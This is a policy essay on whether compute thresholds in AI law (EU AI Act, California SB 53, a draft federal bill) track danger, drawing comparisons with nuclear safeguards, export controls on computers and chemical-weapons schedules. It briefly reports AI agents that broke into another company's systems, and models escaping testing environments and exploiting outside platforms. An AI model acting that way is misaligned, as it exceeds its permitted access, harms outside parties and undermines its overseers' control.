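The thresholds also produce false positives. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's line, but Meta's tests found that it gave people no significant help in planning chemical or biological attacks compared with an internet search. Anyone has been able to download it since July 2024, and no catastrophe has followed. The protein model xTrimoPGLM, which exceeded the old US threshold for biology, may be another false positive. The burden of these errors depends on the duty. For Meta, the burden is testing and documenting a model that turned out to be fairly harmless, which nobody could have been sure of before the tests.

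### Whether another quantity would do better

One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because a more efficient training method lowers the loss even if the compute stays the same. Ranking the Claude models by loss would probably have matched their real abilities more closely.

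But using loss would probably lead to the same mistake with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. If GPT-5's advantage came mainly from that stage, loss measured beforehand would not reflect it.

A regulator could test abilities directly instead. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a sound scale, meaning one on which every point represents the same amount of improvement. A rise from 80 to 90 per cent on a test may be a much larger step than a rise from 40 to 50, or a smaller one. This is a serious problem for measuring how fast AI is improving, but less so for a threshold, which only needs dangerous models to score higher than harmless ones. An uneven scale can still put models in the right order, just as a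 thermometer with unevenly spaced marks can still show which of two rooms is warmer. But if a test measures something other than the danger, the order may be wrong too.

For the Hugging Face break-in, the most relevant quantity may describe how the company ran the model rather than the model itself. The agents were able to attack because OpenAI had not isolated or watched them well enough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, along with the share of AI research that AI performs and how the company divides its compute. A company with weak oversight would do badly on the oversight measure even if its models were small. Nobody has yet tested such a measure against a list of known incidents, and a company that reports on its own oversight has a reason to rate it too highly.

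### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites, chiefly the research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had been building plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

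A lower significant quantity (SQ) would not have exposed Iraq's programme, because the SQ determined how thoroughly inspectors checked declared material, and the danger came from material that Iraq had not declared. If the IAEA had halved the SQ for high enriched uranium to 12.5 kg, inspectors would have checked the reactor fuel more thoroughly but still would never have visited Tarmiya.

Another part of Iraq's effort did depend on the inspection goals. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract high enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and build a single bomb. Inspectors came only about every six months, which would have left Iraq time to extract much of the uranium before anyone noticed. More frequent visits could have made the plan much riskier. The bombing in January 1991 stopped the work, and the IAEA later accounted for the fuel.

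The Agency could therefore have responded to the crash programme by shortening the interval, but to find the hidden plants it needed information about places outside the declared sites. Its later reforms aimed to get that information.

The same distinction applies in California. If the legislature lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, the law would cover more Claude models, but it would still not require a report of an incident like the one at Hugging Face unless officials decided that the deception clause covered it. To require such reports without relying on that clause, the legislature would have to change the definition of an incident.

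### Six cases of non-compliance

Iraq is one of the six states that the IAEA had reported for non-compliance by 2022. Together they make a short list of known dangerous cases for testing the Agency's detection goals:

| State | What it had concealed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment and weapon design | Inspections after the 1991 war |
| Romania | Separation of about 100 milligrams of plutonium in the 1980s | A new government reported it |
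| North Korea | More plutonium separation than it had declared | IAEA analysis of samples, and American satellite images |
| Libya | Purchase of enrichment equipment and a weapon design | Libya gave up the programme in 2003, after secret talks |
| Iran | Enrichment work | An opposition group revealed two sites in 2002, and inspections followed |
| Syria | A suspected reactor | Israel bombed it in 2007, and the United States later published intelligence |

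Inspectors did not discover the problem in any of these cases by finding an SQ missing from a declared plant's accounts. North Korea comes closest because inspectors there relied on measurements, but what they found was that the composition of the plutonium and waste did not match North Korea's account of its work. Romania's case involved only 100 milligrams, one eighty-thousandth of an SQ, so no practicable value for the SQ would have caught it.

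This record has two possible explanations. Inspections may have made diversion from declared sites so risky that governments chose secret plants instead, which would be a success for the detection goals. Or some diversions at large bulk plants may have stayed hidden within the measurement error. The first fits Iraq well, because Iraq spent heavily on secret enrichment while its inspected fuel stayed where it was until 1990. The list cannot rule out the second, since it would not include a diversion that nobody discovered.

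### Results that the IAEA no longer reports

The Agency's yearly report no longer includes the share of facilities where inspectors met the goals, an omission that Heinonen criticised. This makes the goals harder for outsiders to test. Member states also cannot easily tell whether a clean conclusion about a country rests on full inspections or on a decision to inspect less.

The IAEA explained its present approach to its Board in 2013 and 2014. It argues that inspectors should concentrate on how a particular state could obtain a weapon instead of working through the same checklist at every plant. On that view, a table of goals attained mostly measures activity at declared sites. Inspectors in Iraq could have scored well in 1989 while missing the whole secret programme. The Agency also has to protect confidential information about individual states.

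Iraq shows that a good score is not enough, but a bad one would still be informative. If inspectors had met the timeliness goal at only half of the plants with separated plutonium, governments would want to know, whatever else the Agency had learned about those countries. The Agency could report such results as totals for each type of plant, without naming countries.

AI regulators are starting with a similar restriction. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to CalMatters. The exemption is reasonable because a report may describe a security flaw that others could exploit, but it means researchers will depend on the state's summaries to learn which kinds of model were involved.

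### The cases in the table

The table sorts the cases by whether the relevant number raised a flag. Several entries are uncertain, for the reasons given above.

| | The number raised a flag | The number raised no flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous case** | GPT-5 under the EU's line, if outside estimates of its compute are roughly right | Iraq's secret programme under the IAEA's goals; the Hugging Face break-in under SB 53; any dangerous Claude model below California's line |
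| **Harmless case** | Llama 3.1 405B under the EU's line; xTrimoPGLM under the old US line for biology | Most small AI models; most stores where the nuclear material is all present |

The lower right cell contains far more cases than the other three together, but people rarely study them because nothing happened. The upper right cell, which holds the false negatives, is the hardest to fill. Investigators learned about the Iraq case because Iraq lost a war, and about the Hugging Face case because the agents attacked another company's computers. They may never discover less conspicuous cases, so readers cannot tell from the table how common false negatives are.

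One clear false negative is still enough to prove that a threshold can miss a danger. Estimating how often it does so takes many more cases. Suppose the six states in the earlier table were a fair sample of secret nuclear programmes. The accounts flagged none of them, yet the true detection rate could still be as high as 39 per cent with 95 per cent confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39

They are not a fair sample either, because a government that inspections deterred would not appear among them.

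Proving that a threshold works takes even more evidence. Before a regulator could be 95 per cent confident that a compute line misses fewer than one dangerous model in 20, it would have to see the line catch 59 dangerous models in a row:

0.95^59 = 0.048

No regulator can wait for 59 catastrophes, so most of the evidence will have to come from near misses. California already has some. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also mentions several apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. If developers had to report to the state the training compute of the model involved in each incident, officials could count how many of those models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They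 would also need the compute of similar models with no incidents to tell whether the models in the incidents were unusual.

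## Revising a number as technology changes

Drift occurs when a fixed threshold gradually stops matching the danger it was set to mark. A compute threshold can drift in two opposite ways. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, so those models fall below the threshold, while bigger budgets and cheaper chips push ordinary models above it. Fixing the first problem requires a lower threshold and fixing the second requires a higher one, so a regulator can't solve both by changing the number.

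### Dangerous models that fall below the line

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability after t years is:

compute needed = original compute ÷ 6^t

A capability that took 10^26 operations therefore takes 10^25 after 1.29 years, or about 15 months. Older research estimated that the necessary compute halved every nine months, and at that rate the same tenfold fall takes 30 months. The table starts from a capability that needs 10^26 operations today.

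| Years from now | If the need halves every nine months | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

By the faster estimate, a developer could reproduce the capability after three years with less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold. It would also be far cheaper. Heim and Koessler priced the hardware for a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the cost after three years is:

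$70 million ÷ (216 × 2.8) ≈ $115,000

This leaves out the research that produced the better methods, which a newcomer would have to copy or rediscover. Both estimates also average over many abilities, so the compute needed for one dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly.

Schemes that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips also weaken as the computation needed for a given capability falls. Training a model with 10^26 operations in six months takes about 16,000 H100s, but after three years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, training an equally capable model in the same time would take about 74. backslashN saw Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models as bad news for international agreements that depend on such monitoring. One proposal, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster able to use them.

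Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth in model capabilities in recent years, although compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If that is right, regulators cannot put off dealing with the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

### Ordinary models that rise above it

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They first projected the world's total AI compute, using estimates from two sources of 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold growth a year. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight, which produced a median of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed developers would use 40 per cent of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

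The last step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90 per cent of it went to models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run. Kumar and Manning found similar patterns in earlier years and assumed these would continue. They ran the projection 1,000 times with varying assumptions, and the table gives the median number of models above each threshold, with the range that contained 90 per cent of the results.

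| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of models crossing the EU's threshold each year is also forecast to grow. The median forecast is 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so a regulator with enough staff for 2025 would need about twice as many by 2028.

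Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. This is weaker support than a test on new data would be, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes those years. Their database also includes only notable models, so the true numbers may be higher. But some of the models will never be sold in the EU, and the EU's rules would not apply to those.

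The median forecast implied 17 new models above 10^26 operations in 2026. Anthropic is one of the few companies that could have trained them, but most of its 2026 models used fewer operations. This is evidence against the forecast for 10^26, but not necessarily against the one for 10^25, since a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would still exceed the EU's threshold.

The disclosure does not refute the assumption about sizes either, which concerns compute rather than the number of models. A single model trained with 10^27 operations uses as much compute as 20 models trained with 5 × 10^25 each. A company could release mostly smaller models and still spend most of its training compute on one large one.

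The distribution of AI chips suggests a high count of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing power was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of it. An organisation with 1 per cent of the total, or 200,000 H100s, could perform 10^25 operations in about a day and a half at 40 per cent of full speed. Many companies outside the leading group could therefore cross the threshold, although much of their hardware may be busy serving customers. Nobody can check the 2026 forecast by counting models, because most developers do not publish their training compute.

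### A line that follows the largest run

Defining the threshold relative to the frontier can stop the number of regulated models from growing. Kumar and Manning suggest, for example, that a regulator could set the threshold every three months at one-tenth of the largest training run to date. Developers of any model trained above that threshold in the following three months would have extra reporting duties. In their median forecast, this rule covers 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90 per cent range for 2028 is 7 to 35.

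A relative threshold keeps up with growing budgets, but it makes the efficiency problem worse. Suppose the largest run grows fourfold a year while the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls sixfold. If the threshold and the compute needed both start at 10^26 operations, after one year the threshold is 4 × 10^26 and the compute needed is 1.7 × 10^25. The ratio between them grows by a factor of 24 every year. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's distance from the frontier.

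A line set at a tenth of the largest training run also depends on one company's decisions. If the largest run uses 10^27 operations, the line is 10^26. A company that then trains a model with 10^28 raises the line to 10^27 and releases rivals whose models fall below it from their duties, even if the new model is mediocre. Developers can't work out their own status unless someone publishes the size of the largest run, which its owner may regard as a trade secret. The drafter must also decide whether an older model stays regulated after the line has risen past it. If it doesn't, a dangerous model could lose its safeguards just because someone else trained a bigger one.

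The relative threshold is therefore a good way to decide which of the newest models should get a regulator's limited attention. It needs a fixed lower limit or a capability test alongside it if it is also used to measure danger.

### The export limits on computers

The United States had the problem of rising ordinary technology long before AI laws. From the early 1990s it restricted exports of powerful computers, which other countries might use to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They adjusted a processor's speed for the length of the numbers it handled, using this factor:

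1/3 + number of bits ÷ 96

A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. Further rules combined the ratings of several processors in one machine.

In 1995 the Clinton administration divided countries into tiers. For the tier that included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, exporters needed an individual licence to sell a computer above a certain rating to a civilian buyer. The government then raised that rating five times:

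| Announced | Licence threshold for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The final figure was 27 times the first, equivalent to doubling about every 16 months. Ordinary products had driven the increases. In 1999 Apple advertised the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for designers and home users, as so fast that the government treated it as a weapon.

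Congress had made revision slower. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS, and the president could raise that level only after giving Congress 180 days' notice. Computers at the threshold could become about 30 per cent faster during the wait. Congress cut the notice period to 60 days in 2000.

In 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the government for Congress, found that officials had relied on an academic study for the 1995 increase without properly assessing how countries of concern could use such computers for military purposes. In 2000 the GAO reported that MTOPS was outdated as a measure. A buyer could link many small computers, each below the limit, into a cluster more powerful than the machines that needed a licence. The GAO also thought the government had not justified the increase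 to 190,000 MTOPS.

When officials revised the threshold, they mainly asked which computers had become too common to control. This was sensible for an export agency, since a licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine in any shop. But becoming common did not make a computer less dangerous. One that could help a weapon designer in 1995 could still do so in 2002, when anyone could buy it. Each revision kept the rule enforceable but freed more computers that could help design weapons.

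In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance, in weighted trillions of operations per second. It counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The first threshold was 0.75, so a computer with ordinary processors reached it at:

0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion operations per second

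The new measure gave extra weight to the specialised machines that buyers could not easily replace with a cluster of ordinary ones. The threshold still kept rising, reaching 70 by the early 2020s. The formula also leaves out calculations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which developers mostly use to train AI models, so the government needed different measures for its chip rules of 2022 and 2023.

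### Why 8 kilograms could stay

The IAEA's significant quantities (SQs) have hardly changed in the same period. Moore quotes Lyman's observation that the Agency still bases its inspection goals on the uranium values in its first glossary, published in 1980.

It was reasonable for the IAEA to keep its significant quantities (SQs) stable because they depend largely on physics, and the main dispute about the plutonium value is over a factor of two. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a compute threshold is off by a factor of two in less than five months. A regulator who kept a compute threshold for as long as the IAEA has kept its SQs would end up with a number unrelated to the danger.

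A stable value also lets inspectors compare a plant's results over decades, and it keeps governments from accusing the Agency of changing the rules to suit a rival. Moore adds that the Agency is chronically short of money, so any change to the SQs leads to a political argument among the member states that would pay for the extra inspections.

But a stable threshold also preserves any error in the original number. If 8 kg was too high in 1977, it has been too high ever since, and the physics changes too slowly to prompt anyone to revisit it. Moore wants governments to keep evaluating the gap between the SQ and the amount needed for a weapon, and to adjust the values if the risk becomes too great.

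### The 20 per cent line

A threshold with a physical basis can still become outdated if people start to handle the material in different amounts. This may be happening to the threshold of 20 per cent uranium-235, which separates high enriched uranium from low enriched uranium. A state supposedly has to enrich low enriched uranium further before it can make a weapon.

The mass of uranium needed for a chain reaction falls as enrichment rises, with no sharp change at 20 per cent. A bare ball of uranium metal can sustain a chain reaction at about 50 kg if it is enriched to 93 per cent, and at roughly 800 kg if enriched to 20 per cent. Surrounding the ball with a material that reflects neutrons back into it reduces both figures. So the line was partly a judgement that nobody would have enough uranium just below 20 per cent to make a bomb with it. That was reasonable when the main civil users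 were research reactors with small amounts of fuel.

Several companies now plan power reactors that would run on high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which is enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent. Many designs use fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent, and some need tonnes of it. In June 2024, Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel argued in the journal *Science* that a state could make a weapon from such fuel without enriching it further. They estimated that a weapon would need between several hundred kilograms and about a tonne, which a single reactor might hold. They suggested limiting fuel for power reactors to 10 or 12 per cent and asked for a new review by the American weapons laboratories.

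The consequences of the present line are abrupt. A tonne of uranium at 19.75 per cent contains 197.5 kg of uranium-235, and the SQ for low enriched uranium is 75 kg:

197.5 ÷ 75 = 2.6 SQs, with a timeliness goal of one year

At 20 per cent it contains 200 kg, and the SQ for high enriched uranium is 25 kg:

200 ÷ 25 = 8 SQs, with a timeliness goal of one month

An increase in enrichment of a quarter of a percentage point across the threshold triples the number of significant quantities (SQs) in a stock of uranium and shortens the detection goal from a year to a month, although stocks just below and just above the threshold would be almost equally useful to a weapon designer.

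Supporters of the new reactors reply that a bomb containing hundreds of kilograms of uranium would be very heavy and hard to design, and that no country is known to have built one. A state that wanted a weapon would do better to enrich the fuel further, which would give inspectors a chance to notice. Some of the fuel also consists of tiny coated particles, and recovering the uranium from them would be laborious.

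The argument about weight is strong for a missile but weaker for a bomb carried by ship or truck. The argument about further enrichment can support either side, because about nine-tenths of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapon grade is done by the time it reaches 20 per cent, and a state with a small hidden enrichment plant could do the rest quickly. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute over whether the fuel would work in a bomb without further enrichment, because the answer depends on design calculations that governments keep secret.

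The IAEA could reduce the risk under either theory by checking stocks of several hundred kilograms of such fuel more than once a year. Member states would not have to agree on a new definition of high enriched uranium.

### Who may change the number

How quickly a threshold can change depends mostly on who has to agree. The table compares five procedures. The last column shows how far the compute needed for a given capability would fall during the wait, assuming it falls sixfold a year.

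| Procedure | Who decides | Wait | Fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment of the NPT | A majority of the parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's Board | No amendment since the treaty took effect in 1970 | Not meaningful |
| Technical annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention | The parties, by a simplified procedure | 20 months for the first change to its lists of chemicals | 20-fold |
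| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | 3 to 6 months after adoption | 1.6- to 2.4-fold |
| Line relative to the frontier | Nobody, once the formula is law | None | The line may rise as the need falls |
| California's annual report | The legislature, on the advice of the Department of Technology | About a year | Sixfold |

Treaty amendment has the strongest claim to legitimacy, because an amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it, but it is nearly useless for a number that has to change. The NPT's negotiators avoided this problem by leaving the figures out of the treaty, so the IAEA could revise its significant quantities without an amendment.

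A technical annex is a compromise in which the parties agree in advance that some details can be changed more easily than the treaty itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a procedure for its lists of controlled chemicals. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding agents of this type to the lists. The change took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the proposal. That was quick for a treaty with more than 190 parties, but an AI threshold could be badly out of date by then.

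The EU's procedure is the fastest in the table that still involves a decision. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The Commission must consult experts from the member states, and the Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months. Elected politicians therefore keep a veto but do not have to vote for every change. The weakness is that companies can concentrate their lobbying on one institution, and they know more about their own models than its officials do. The Commission had not used the power by early December 2026.

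California chose a slower route in SB 53, which only asks state officials for advice on the definition. An earlier version would have let them adjust it by regulation. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on three definitions. These are meant to ensure that "frontier model" covers models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" covers companies at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" covers those with ample resources. The department must also match its recommendations to any definitions in federal law, as far as that fits the act's purposes.

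The legislature has used a fixed number to pursue a relative aim, covering the best models but not ordinary ones. If many ordinary models cross 10^26 operations, a higher threshold would fit that aim better, but if some of the best models use less, as Anthropic's disclosure indicates, a lower one would. The department may have to report that both have happened, in which case no single compute threshold would achieve that aim.

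The first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports showed no filing under the report's entry, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the department waits until the deadline to recommend a new definition and the legislature passes it in the 2027 session, the definition would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when the report appeared might need only 1.7 × 10^25.

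An advisory report also gives companies two chances to lobby, first when the department consults them and again in the legislature. But it also means that no official can extend the law to new companies without a vote. That is an advantage when crossing the threshold brings heavy duties, but the delay seems hard to justify when companies only have to file reports.

California may change other parts of the law before it revises the compute threshold. The recommendations the Governor summarised in November 2026 include powers to order a model's emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. The summary does not propose a new compute threshold, and neither power would need one.

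Slow revision also requires a larger safety margin in the first value. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold that has to last two years should start at a thirty-sixth of the compute at which danger is currently expected. A threshold that low covers many more harmless models. Faster revision therefore also benefits companies, because it lets the regulator start with a higher number.

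### The dispute over 10^25

In late 2026, Americans were arguing over whether a federal law should use the EU's figure or a higher one. In June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that the law cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the three state laws. These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator.

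Anthropic would apply these duties only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with a $300 million research budget that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and earned $40 million from it would be exempt.

Under the framework, a government agency would review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year to keep them current. Anthropic expects that the law may later need a threshold based on capabilities, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

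In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the opening of a post in which he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs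 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the argument that leading models now use about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. On this argument, smaller firms would face rules written for much more advanced systems, with costs that large companies could absorb more easily.

The objection would be strong against a threshold based on compute alone. Kumar and Manning's median forecast puts 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, with the number more than doubling in two years. But Anthropic's size test would exempt many of the developers, and a company with half a billion dollars in AI revenue is not small in the ordinary sense. Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because the revenue figure would rise only with inflation. If AI companies grow much faster than prices, more of them will cross it every year. An annual review could correct this if the agency has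 the power to act on the findings.

Critics on the other side thought the draft too rigid to keep up with the technology. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state laws such as SB 53, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. This complaint concerns the duties rather than the compute figure, but letting officials revise a threshold is of limited use if they cannot revise the duties attached to it.

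The size test protects small companies from rules that ordinary models do not need, but it also exempts small companies whose models are dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, more small companies will be able to train such models. The test therefore reduces the harm from growing budgets but not the harm from better algorithms. Anthropic's suggested capability threshold would help only if it also applied to small developers.

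The two sides also disagree about how much compute frontier models use. If the leading models take 10^27 operations to train, a threshold of 10^25 is 1 per cent of that and will cover many models well behind the frontier. Kaplan's statement suggests that some frontier models used less than 10^26. If one used 5 × 10^25, a threshold of 10^25 would be a fifth of its total, and a threshold of 10^26 would not cover it.

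Both descriptions could be accurate, because Kaplan was describing most, not all, of the Claude models released in 2026, and other companies may use more compute than Anthropic. Before choosing a figure, Congress could find out by asking each leading developer for a confidential list of its recent models, with each model's compute use and results on tests for dangerous capabilities.

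## Tying the number back to the obligation

Legislatures will often be late to revise a threshold, so the rule also has to deal with cases that the current threshold misclassifies. One solution is to keep the duty in force alongside the number and empower someone to apply the duty directly. This makes the rule less predictable, and the parties have to trust whoever holds that power.

### The EU's presumption and its exceptions

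The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains no compute figure. It covers risks specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The compute threshold determines who has to prove what:

1. A provider notifies the European Commission that its model has passed 10^25 operations, or will pass it, and the presumption of high-impact capabilities applies.
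2. With the notification, the provider may argue that this particular model exceptionally presents no systemic risk.
3. The Commission decides. The burden of proof is on the provider, and under myctrl.tools' *Article 52.3*, a copy of the provision, the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated.
4. If a model is below the line, the Commission may designate it anyway, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
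5. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, it must give objective, detailed reasons that are new since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered users. The Act does not weight these criteria. It presumes a high reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but nobody can count those users until the model is on sale.

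Both exceptions could correct errors described earlier. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with only a third of the threshold compute but matched or beat a model above the threshold, so the Commission could have designated it based on its test results. Meta could now argue that Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, no longer has high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines these by comparison with the most advanced models. Rebuttals like this would remove ordinary models from the regulated group as the frontier advances, but only one at a time.

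As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public example of either route. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, according to the copy published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. Readers could not tell from even a complete list which providers had tried and failed to rebut the presumption. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models also began only in August 2026, so the design is largely untested.

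Developers below the threshold lose the most predictability. A developer above it knows the duties apply unless it wins an exception, but one at 8 × 10^24 operations has to guess how officials will weigh seven criteria. Everyone has to trust the Commission to use both powers evenly, and the Commission has to rely largely on evidence from the provider.

### A ban on purposes, with lists beneath it

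The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states its obligation in qualitative terms and uses numbers only to direct inspectors' attention. It counts any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and holds it in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

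The treaty then sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and adds a category for other organic chemicals. The table gives the main annual amounts at which a plant or site becomes subject to declaration and routine inspection.

| Category | Example | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin | 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical work | All declared facilities |
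| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 also sets a true limit of one tonne on the total amount of these chemicals a state may hold, whatever the permitted purpose.

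A plant that handles 900 kg of thiodiglycol a year does not have to declare it. If all of it were converted, that amount would make about 1.2 tonnes of mustard gas. A state that made the gas this way would break the treaty as surely as one that used 900 tonnes of thiodiglycol, although routine inspectors would have no reason to visit the plant.

The general purpose criterion has mattered in practice. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules because factories use it in enormous amounts, but international investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used it as a weapon in 2018 and so breached the treaty. The Novichok agent used in Salisbury that year was not on a schedule either. The parties took 20 months to change the schedules, but using the agent as a weapon was illegal throughout.

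The definition depends on intention, which inspectors cannot observe. The words "types and quantities" partly solve this problem by letting inspectors treat the amount as evidence of intention. A laboratory with five grams of a nerve agent may well be testing gas masks, but a factory with 50 tonnes is not.

The drawback of this design is that parties may disagree for years about which purposes are permitted. The treaty allows chemicals for law enforcement, and in 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, killing more than 120 hostages. The member states did not decide until December 2021 that police use of such chemicals in aerosol form was inconsistent with the treaty. The design also relies on national authorities to police small plants, and on governments to accuse one another when they suspect a violation. Any party may demand a challenge inspection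 at short notice, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

California's vetoed SB 1047 partly followed this approach. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but only if the model was above the compute threshold. A full equivalent would forbid the release of any model that posed such a risk, regardless of compute, and use the threshold only to decide which developers had to report.

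### Judging a whole state

After missing Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA also needed a way to look beyond declared material. In 1997 its Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that supplements a state's existing safeguards agreement. The state declares activities that need not involve nuclear material, such as enrichment research, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and uranium mining. Inspectors can visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice if they are already at a site. They can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared material.

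Where such a protocol is in force, the Agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. For other states, it normally concludes only that the declared material did. The Agency can draw the broader conclusion only if analysts have found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. In recent years, it has done so for a little over 70 states a year.

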